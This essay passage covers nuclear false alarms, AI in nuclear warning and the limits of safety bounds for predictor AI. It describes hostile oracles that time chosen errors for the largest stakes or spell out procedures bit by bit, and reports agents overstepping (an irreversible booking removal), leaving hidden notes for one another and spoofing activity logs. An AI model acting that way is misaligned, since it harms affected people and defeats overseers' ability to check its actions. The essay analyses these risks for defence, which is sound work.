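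It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Specialists on Soviet forces argue that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before launching, and that several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after him. If officers there had believed it, they might have issued a preliminary command allowing a launch order to pass down the chain of command. Accounts also conflict on whether the alarm had already reached higher command. Forden and colleagues think it may have reached the General Staff automatically, but according to an unsourced list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, it stopped inside the satellite system.

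Petrov believed that the investigators who later examined his conduct wanted to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one of the two would always be free of reflections. The two satellites gave independent views of the same missile bases, although both still relied on infrared light.

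### Two readings of the record

Officials found these events reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had recognised that the machines' information was wrong. They also defended SAC's decision to start the engines as prudent, and said many more decisions would have been needed before an attack. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that further false alerts were possible, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of irretrievable action.

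The procedures support this reading to some extent. Until SAC changed its rule, a false display was very likely to get the engines started, so algorithmic sensitivity at that step was close to 1, but starting engines by mistake does little harm. The false displays had no effect at the step where a mistake would do the most harm. An institution that arranges its decisions this way can tolerate a great many false answers.

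Critics reply that the people did less well than the outcome suggests. On 3 June, NORAD reported within three minutes that the sensors showed nothing. The alert still lasted another half hour, during which a command aircraft took off and the Pentagon's duty officer moved the conference up a level. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* offers a less generous explanation, that officers followed their checklist despite having good reason to distrust the screen. None of them had the option of recording that the system was misbehaving and that they didn't know why.

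Scott Sagan of Stanford University, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for problems in how they had designed the command system. He adds that the same false alarm might have gone worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, because on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine force launched four missiles for training, and the launch led to a separate threat assessment conference.

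Raising military readiness can be dangerous because the other side may see it and respond. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might mistake the American alert for preparation for an attack and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. One official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A false warning could therefore cause the war it predicted, even if nobody launched a missile in direct response to it.

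There are too few cases to decide between the two readings. Even if people had a 50% chance of failing each time, they would stop three false alarms in a row one time in eight. The 147 possible threats that duty officers assessed are better evidence, since a run that long without disaster would be unlikely if even one in 50 went badly wrong. But most of those threats were probably easy to dismiss. Because nobody ever called a missile attack conference, the record gives no evidence of how a US president would judge a false warning with a few minutes to decide.

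Whether a false alarm is caught in time also depends on war plans, which can change. Bruce Blair, a researcher on nuclear command, argued that the United States weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s when it built the option of launching under attack into its war plans. Earlier plans had relied more on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. The same false alarm, seen by the same officers, has more influence on the decision to launch under the later plans.

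### What officers could see besides the alarm

Officers recognised all three false alarms partly because they had more information than a yes or no. Petrov's screen showed an implausible number of missiles. In June 1980, the command posts compared numbers that should have matched and didn't. If the screens at SAC and the Pentagon had shown only the word "attack", officers would not have seen that discrepancy.

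A supporter of the narrow channel could reply that the extra information helped only because the faults were accidental. A chip that inserts twos at random will eventually report something absurd. A hostile oracle that knew how officers reasoned would report several hundred missiles, show the same figure on every screen, and choose a week when both countries were already tense. Limiting the oracle to one word would prevent that deception, but it would also leave the officers no details to check for errors.

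The officers' best protection against either kind of error was information that didn't come through the doubtful machine, such as direct satellite feeds. The rule SAC adopted after June 1980 relies on such information, as does Hart and Goldwater's recommendation that one command continue to decide whether the country is under attack and another decide how to respond.

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony by Congress's audit agency in 1985, reported that false alarms had continued after NORAD had worked on their causes. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the later failures had not triggered alerts.

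### AI in warning and in command

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defence act, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The section also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks, as long as it doesn't make critical weapons easier to compromise.

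Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024). In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, call the agreement a valuable first step but say the nuclear powers have made modest progress since their own 2024 article.

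Neither commitment would have prevented any of the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. People controlled the weapons, and the errors arose earlier, in the sensors, computers and messages those people relied on to know what was happening. A president could make the final decision alone and still base it on a one-word output from a machine.

It is uncertain how far AI has entered that earlier stage. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon is using AI in the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, but that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict and prevent an enemy's launch. This evidence is indirect. Both accounts could be right,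 because software that predicts launches may count as intelligence work rather than nuclear command.

A predicted launch is harder to confirm than a detected one. Before a missile takes off, there is no burning motor for a satellite to see and no object for a radar to track, so the two-sensor rule can't apply. Acting on the prediction could also cause the launch, if the enemy saw preparations to destroy its missiles and decided to use them first.

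*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present US warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could change how warning systems process, verify and present information. Better processing might remove some false alarms. For example, a model trained on past sunlight reflections could have warned Petrov that the sun was in line with the base.

But if one model combined the satellite and radar data, an error in that model would be a shared cause. In the earlier example, shared causes accounted for only a tenth of each sensor's errors but raised the chance of a double false alarm from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. The 2023 reconstruction of the June alarms raises a related problem. SAC could settle its doubts in 1980 by telephoning NORAD, but the call might not help if the screen showed the output of an AI system and nobody at NORAD knew how it had reached its conclusion.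 Keeping the raw sensor data on a separate screen would preserve the check if officers still had time to look at it.

Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian news report, describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing. The participants were more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the strike, and others that an automated system would launch it if it detected NATO intervening. When the threat was automated, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe it, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support backing down.

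A government might therefore benefit from automating its weapons, or from pretending to. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was partly automated. If it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles.

The experiment doesn't measure what a warning officer would do with a machine's assessment, and the court studies are a poor substitute because a judge who doubts a score, unlike a warning officer, can adjourn. Familiarity with errors may matter more, since someone who has rarely seen a system fail has less reason to resist automation bias. Officers in 1980 knew their equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, and Petrov knew his satellites were new.

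A better system would also give duty officers less practice at assessing threats. In the 18 months to June 1980, they assessed a possible threat about twice a week. If an AI filter had correctly dismissed 99% of those cases before anyone saw them, the officers would have assessed one or two in the whole period, and they would have known that the filter was almost always right.

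## How many wrong answers serious harm takes, and what limits it

Views about oracles differ most on whether serious harm takes one wrong answer or many. If it takes many, a system with no hidden aim will almost never cause it, because its mistakes won't all push toward the same harm. If a single wrong answer is enough, any system can cause serious harm by accident, however good its record. For example, a warning filter that is almost always right could still dismiss the one real attack.

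### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue for an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming that serious harm takes many wrong answers. They consider harms "unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction", which need either many errors or very large ones. Their examples are a system that escapes human oversight by copying itself to an outside server, and a single company or government that gains far too much power.

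Their most detailed example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and blocks the harmful ones. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might have to influence each of them gradually, over 100 replies that the predictor wrongly passes as safe. That takes 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

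0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call the figure of one in 100 illustrative and say that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

Now suppose a regulator asks whether to approve a drug for ten million patients, and one wrong "yes" would do the harm. By the same reasoning, one in 100 predictors is dangerous. The bound multiplies this share by C, the largest factor by which training can increase it. If C is 1,000, the bound is 10, which gives no assurance because no probability exceeds 1. If the regulator asks about 100 such drugs and a mistake about any of them would be serious, about 63% of predictors would make at least one.

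A single error can still be rare if it has to be very large. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues work through a simple case in which a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. For a predictor that gives a million answers, this implies a chance of about one in 44 that a particular answer is wrong in the harmful direction by at least twice the typical error. For six times the typical error, the chance is about one in a billion. If 100 particular answers all have to be wrong in the harmful direction by at least twice the typical error, the chance is about one in 10^164. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate weakens if training hardly penalises the harmful errors.

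How large an error has to be to cause serious harm depends partly on the institution. Suppose approving a drug is worth +B if it works and −B if it doesn't, so the regulator's threshold is 0.5. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.45, a small error can get the drug approved, but the approval loses only 0.1B on average. If the evidence supports 0.05, the approval loses 0.9B on average, but the predictor has to report at least ten times the right figure to get the drug approved. A threshold that matches the real benefits and harms gives some protection, since the most harmful mistakes require the largest errors.

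Training may do little to prevent a large error on a single question, because the training objective averages over many questions. If there are a million with equal weight, being badly wrong about one adds only a millionth of that question's penalty to the average. Bengio and colleagues require developers to give safety-relevant questions a substantial total weight, but that weight is divided among all of those questions.

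### The reply that honest mistakes are a separate problem

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to cover this case, since their bound leaves out honest mistakes. In a separate argument about accuracy, they say that with enough computing power, the predictor will almost never be confident about something the evidence leaves uncertain. They add that this applies to the questions people ask overall, so any given predictor may still be overconfident about a few unusual ones. For critical uses, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding the answer when uncertainty is large.

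This division of work is reasonable because a regulator can treat a disinterested predictor's mistakes as accidents, estimate how often they happen from past errors, and insure against them. But the regulator first needs reason to believe that the mistakes are accidents, and a single wrong answer provides very little evidence either way.

Bengio and colleagues write that intention is hard to be sure of but has a recognisable statistical signature, because it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour without that aim would almost never reach. Ten thousand errors in the same direction would have this signature, but one wrong answer about a drug would not, because one honest predictor in 100 might give the same answer. After the harm, the regulator couldn't tell from that answer whether the system had made a mistake or had waited for that question to give a wrong answer on purpose.

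### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers and gets one wrong. Of these answers, 9,999 carry stakes of $1,000 each and one carries $10 million. If the error falls at random, its average cost is

(9,999 × $1,000 + $10,000,000) / 10,000 ≈ $2,000.

If an oracle that is right 99.99% of the time chooses where to be wrong, the error costs $10 million, which is 5,000 times as much as an error by an equally accurate oracle that doesn't choose.

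The average loss of $2,000 is also a little misleading, because half of it comes from an almost certain loss of $1,000 and half from a one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million. A regulator with a disinterested oracle would still want to know about that chance.

If every answer carried stakes of $2,000, a deliberately chosen error would do no more harm than a random one. The extra harm from a hidden motive therefore depends on how unequal the stakes are. For a single error, the ratio of the worst chosen harm to the average random harm is the largest stake divided by the average stake. A lender that makes a million loans of similar size has little to fear from an oracle that chooses when to err, but the danger is much greater for an institution that decides one enormous case among thousands of small ones. The oracle's record on the small cases is almost no evidence of how it will answer the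 large one.

Random checks do little here. If staff check 100 of the 10,000 answers at random, there is a 1% chance that they include the wrong one, whether or not the oracle chose which answer to get wrong. But if they check only the answer worth $10 million, using evidence that doesn't come from the oracle, the most that one chosen error can cost falls to $1,000.

To do this, the institution has to know which answer has large consequences before it acts. A regulator usually knows, since it can count the patients affected. But if the oracle's answers are public, the institution may not know, because anyone could make a large payment depend on one of them, as AIG and its trading partners did with AIG's credit rating.

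### One fault repeated over a million decisions

Errors in low-stakes decisions can add up to the same loss if many of those decisions depend on one model. Suppose all lenders use the same model to assess a million applicants, and a fault raises its error rate from 5% to 6%. That adds 10,000 wrong decisions, and if each costs someone $1,000, the total is $10 million.

If each of the million answers had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 50,000 would be wrong, give or take a few hundred. An extra 10,000 would be practically impossible. If the answers share a model, one bad data source or one wrongly set cut-off can cause that many extra errors.

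A shared model also concentrates its mistakes on the same people. Suppose ten lenders each have their own model that wrongly refuses 6% of good applicants, and all of them could switch to a shared model that wrongly refuses 5%. Each lender does better by switching, because it wrongly refuses 50,000 out of a million good applicants instead of 60,000. But if the old models' errors were independent, almost certainly nobody was refused by all ten lenders, whereas with the shared model all 50,000 are. Real lenders are somewhere in between, since their separate models rely on much of the same data.

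Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared algorithm can leave people worse off overall even if it beats every alternative available to each firm. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that systems can converge on the same outcomes even if they share only some components. It also discusses the term "algorithmic leviathan", which refers to automated systems that make uniform judgements across much of a sector.

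It is less certain how much harm this does in practice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and considers the loss of information a stronger objection. In lending, for example, nobody finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid unless some lender takes the risk. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg found in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants identify suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for high-risk people. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studies AI agents in a freight market where their choices affect prices, capacities and ratings. The agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions.

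Shared causes also affect the chatbot calculation, because the figure of 10^−20,000 assumes that the 10,000 errors are independent. If the predictor wrongly classifies a certain kind of flattery as harmless, that one flaw could produce all of them, and the share of dangerous predictors would again be about one in 100.

Bengio and colleagues allow for this in principle, because their appendix counts only independent errors. They also expect a systematic misunderstanding to be rare, since it would tend to conflict with the predictor's other answers when people rephrase a question or ask about its consequences, and training penalises such conflicts. This seems plausible for a misunderstood word, but less so for a false belief about the world that fits everything else in the data.

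Repeated errors are easier to find than isolated ones. If auditors establish the right decision for 10,000 applicants drawn at random from the million, the measured error rate will usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate, so a one-point rise will stand out. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a fault that affects thousands of small decisions but poor at catching a single wrong answer in a large case.

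### Spelling out a program in yes/no answers

A series of short answers can also add up to one long answer. Some critics of oracles have sketched a proof that a yes/no oracle could cause a catastrophe this way. The oracle has a goal and knows a procedure that would achieve it. It answers every question correctly until people trust it completely. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, so if people ask "Is the first bit 1?", "Is the second bit 1?" and so on, the oracle can dictate the whole procedure. People then carry it out without understanding what it does.

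One objection is that nobody would ask such questions, and that they would be easy to forbid. The sketch does assume a lot, since people have to ask for the bits in the right order and then run a program they can't interpret. Someone who asked one question a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17 days to get a kilobyte, and would presumably notice what was happening.

But there are ordinary reasons to ask a long series of yes/no questions. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers only by pointing to evidence that competent people can check, such as the location of a lost aircraft. He says a genie that said only "hotter" or "colder" while people searched would be more or less equivalent, because of binary search. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so 30 answers are enough to find one item among about a billion.

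A chemist with a billion candidate compounds could sensibly ask whether the best cancer drug is in the first half of the list, then which half of that half, and so on. Each answer is one bit, but together they let the oracle choose any compound it likes. Suppose one compound in a million would cause a disaster that the chemist's tests would miss. If the oracle chose once between two compounds picked at random, the risk would be at most two in a million. But over the whole search, a hostile oracle has about a thousand disastrous compounds to choose from.

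The chemist can't fix this by asking each question several times, because a hostile oracle can repeat its lie and Scientist AI would repeat its honest mistakes. Repetition does reduce random errors. If an oracle gives a random wrong answer one time in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Aaronson's version is safer than the chemist's search because people can check where the genie sends them, but a check covers only what it tests. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz pointed out that a plan that sounds good to people is not necessarily one that would solve climate change. A binary search for the most convincing plan would find one that human judges rate highly, whether or not it would work. He suspected that an adversarial oracle would be far more likely to bring about a dystopia than a utopia.

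True answers can do harm too. Another commenter suggested asking the genie for the passwords to other people's email accounts. A password of eight random characters from a standard keyboard takes 53 yes/no questions to find.

A computer program can ask such questions much faster than a person. Bengio and colleagues note that their predictor can estimate the truth of statements about which token, or fragment of text, comes next in a document, and that these estimates would match those of an ordinary language model. A short script that repeatedly asked for the next token and added it to the text would therefore turn an oracle that only judges statements into one that writes essays and code. Rules about the form of each answer don't prevent this, so the operators would have to limit the total number of answers and control who or what can ask.

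### Refusing to answer

An oracle that may decline a question has a third possible answer, because people can learn something from the refusal. Aaronson makes this point about his genie. When it fails to produce evidence, people can infer that there isn't any. A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers has the same problem.

Suppose one compound in 1,000 would make an effective poison. Someone asks about many compounds, and the guardrail withholds its answer for 90% of the poisonous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. After a refusal, the probability that the compound is poisonous is

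(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%,

up from 0.1%. In log-odds, the measure that Bengio and colleagues use, the refusal has added about 4.5. If the designers had set the limit for a single answer at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the refusal would have revealed far more than the limit seems to allow.

Their check on each answer misses this leak because it compares releasing the answer with withholding it, so withholding always counts as adding nothing. Their measure of the system's total risk includes the leak because it compares the system with one that never answers, whose refusals carry no information. The operators could avoid the leak by refusing all questions about which compounds are poisonous, whatever the answer, but they would then lose the harmless answers too.

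Refusals also make an accuracy record less useful. An oracle that has been right every time it answered may have declined the questions that mattered most. If a regulator approves a drug only after a "yes", a refusal blocks the drug just as a "no" does, but it doesn't appear in the record as an error. The regulator should therefore record refusals alongside mistakes and check which cases the oracle refused.

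### What a safety argument has to show

The loss to expect from one wrong answer can be written as

f × r × L,

where L is the loss if the mistake stands, f is the chance that officials act on the answer when they would otherwise have decided correctly, and r is the share of the loss that remains after someone discovers the mistake and reverses the decision. Bandwidth isn't in the formula. It matters because it limits which answers the oracle can give, and so how large L can be.

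A safety argument therefore has to start by estimating L for the worst answer on the list, counting a refusal as an answer. It then needs the number of answers, with a whole search counted as one long answer and a shared model counted as one oracle, however many institutions use it. It also needs an estimate of f, measured under officials' real working conditions and measured again as they come to trust the system.

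If the developers can show that the system's errors aren't aimed at particular answers, the expected total loss is the number of answers times the error rate times the average loss per error. If they can't, the institution has to assume that the errors will fall on the answers where they cause the largest losses, and will keep falling there until somebody notices.

Finally, the argument has to account for whether people can undo the action. Suppose a regulator follows its oracle nine times in ten, but limits each new approval so that only 1% of the possible loss, L, can occur before it finds out about a mistake. The expected loss from a false "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.01 × L, or 0.009L. If a regulator follows its oracle only one time in five but approves drugs for everyone at once, the expected loss is 0.2L, about 22 times as much.

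An action that seems reversible may not be. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately told it to reverse this, but it couldn't restore the booking. Little was at stake, but nobody had tested whether the removal could be undone before the agent acted.

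Lu and Bengio treat a disinterested predictor as one of several layers of protection. Before an AI agent does something consequential, the predictor would estimate the likely effects, and independent checks would establish whether the action was authorised and aimed at the right target. The surrounding software could then allow the action, require a new plan, pass the decision to a person or fall back on a safe default. So Bengio, who led the work on the bound, is not proposing that anyone rely on the bound alone.

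The layers have to be independent, and it is also easy to assume wrongly that they are. Lu and Bengio report that in tests at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another in a service for installing software packages. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried out a way to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. Unlike an oracle, these agents could use tools, but the episode suggests that auditors should rely on records that the system can't write to.

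### A loan, a drug and a missile alert

The table applies these five questions to three of the decisions described earlier. The loan amounts come from the example of the lender that earns $2,000 when a borrower repays and loses $38,000 on a default.

| Question | Loan | Drug for ten million patients | Missile alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | Approve a borrower who defaults, at a cost of $38,000 | Approve a harmful drug, or refuse one that saves lives | "Attack" when there is none, or "no attack" during one |
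| Number of answers | Perhaps a million from one model | Few, with very unequal stakes | Constant checks, almost all "no" |
| How far officials follow it | Always, if there is a hard cut-off | Nobody has measured this for an oracle | Very often for starting engines, unknown for launching |
| Main worry about why it errs | A fault shared by many decisions | An error aimed at the largest case | A shared fault, or an error timed for a crisis |
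| Whether people can undo it | Mostly, though lost money may not come back | They can withdraw approval but not cure every injury | They can stop engines but not recall missiles |

For loans, random audits are the most useful measure, because lenders make many decisions with similar stakes. To check whether the model's refusals are right, a lender could accept 1,000 refused applicants at random and see how many repay. If the model is right that only 90% of them will repay, about 100 will default and the lender will lose about $2 million. If a fault has led the model to refuse people who repay 97% of the time, about 30 will default and the lender will make about $800,000.

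*Systemizing Multiplicity* cites research showing that people strongly dislike randomness in automated decisions. This could make the audit unpopular, even though it only gives loans to people who would otherwise be refused. A lender can also start new customers on a small credit limit and raise it as they repay, which caps the loss on each mistaken approval. If lenders use scorers that rely on different data, a fault in one can't shut an applicant out everywhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that institutions sharing a model lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

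Random audits would hardly help with drugs, because there are few answers and one may matter more than all the others. Staged approval would help much more. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000. If the regulator approves it for all ten million patients at once, it will injure about 10,000. If the regulator first allows only 3,000 patients to take it, about three will be injured, and there is a 95% chance of at least one injury. The patients' health also provides evidence that is independent of the oracle.

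Staging protects less well against rare or slow injuries. If the drug injures one patient in 100,000, the chance of seeing a case among the first 3,000 patients is only 3%, though the drug would injure about 100 of the ten million. An oracle that chose its errors to cause harm would approve drugs like this, so the regulator would need to keep watching after it extended the approval. And if the drug works and the disease is deadly, the other 9,997,000 patients wait while the regulator watches the first 3,000. If a year's delay would kill one patient in 1,000, about 10,000 would die during a one-year wait, as many as the injuries the wait was meant to prevent.

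These measures can help least with missile alerts. Commanders already act in stages and confirm alarms with a second kind of sensor. Too few real attacks have occurred for an audit to show how often the system would miss one. Drills can test the officers, but in November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live warning screens.

The remaining measure is to limit what an alarm can trigger. Nobody can recall a missile, so r is 1 for a launch, and L is larger than in any of the other cases. The safety argument therefore depends on keeping f very close to zero. A government can do this by forbidding any launch on a warning alone, however good the machine's record. Under that rule, a false "attack" can directly do no more than raise the level of alert, although the other side may respond to that. The government would also have to absorb the first strikes of a real attack before it responded, and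 its forces would have to be able to survive them.
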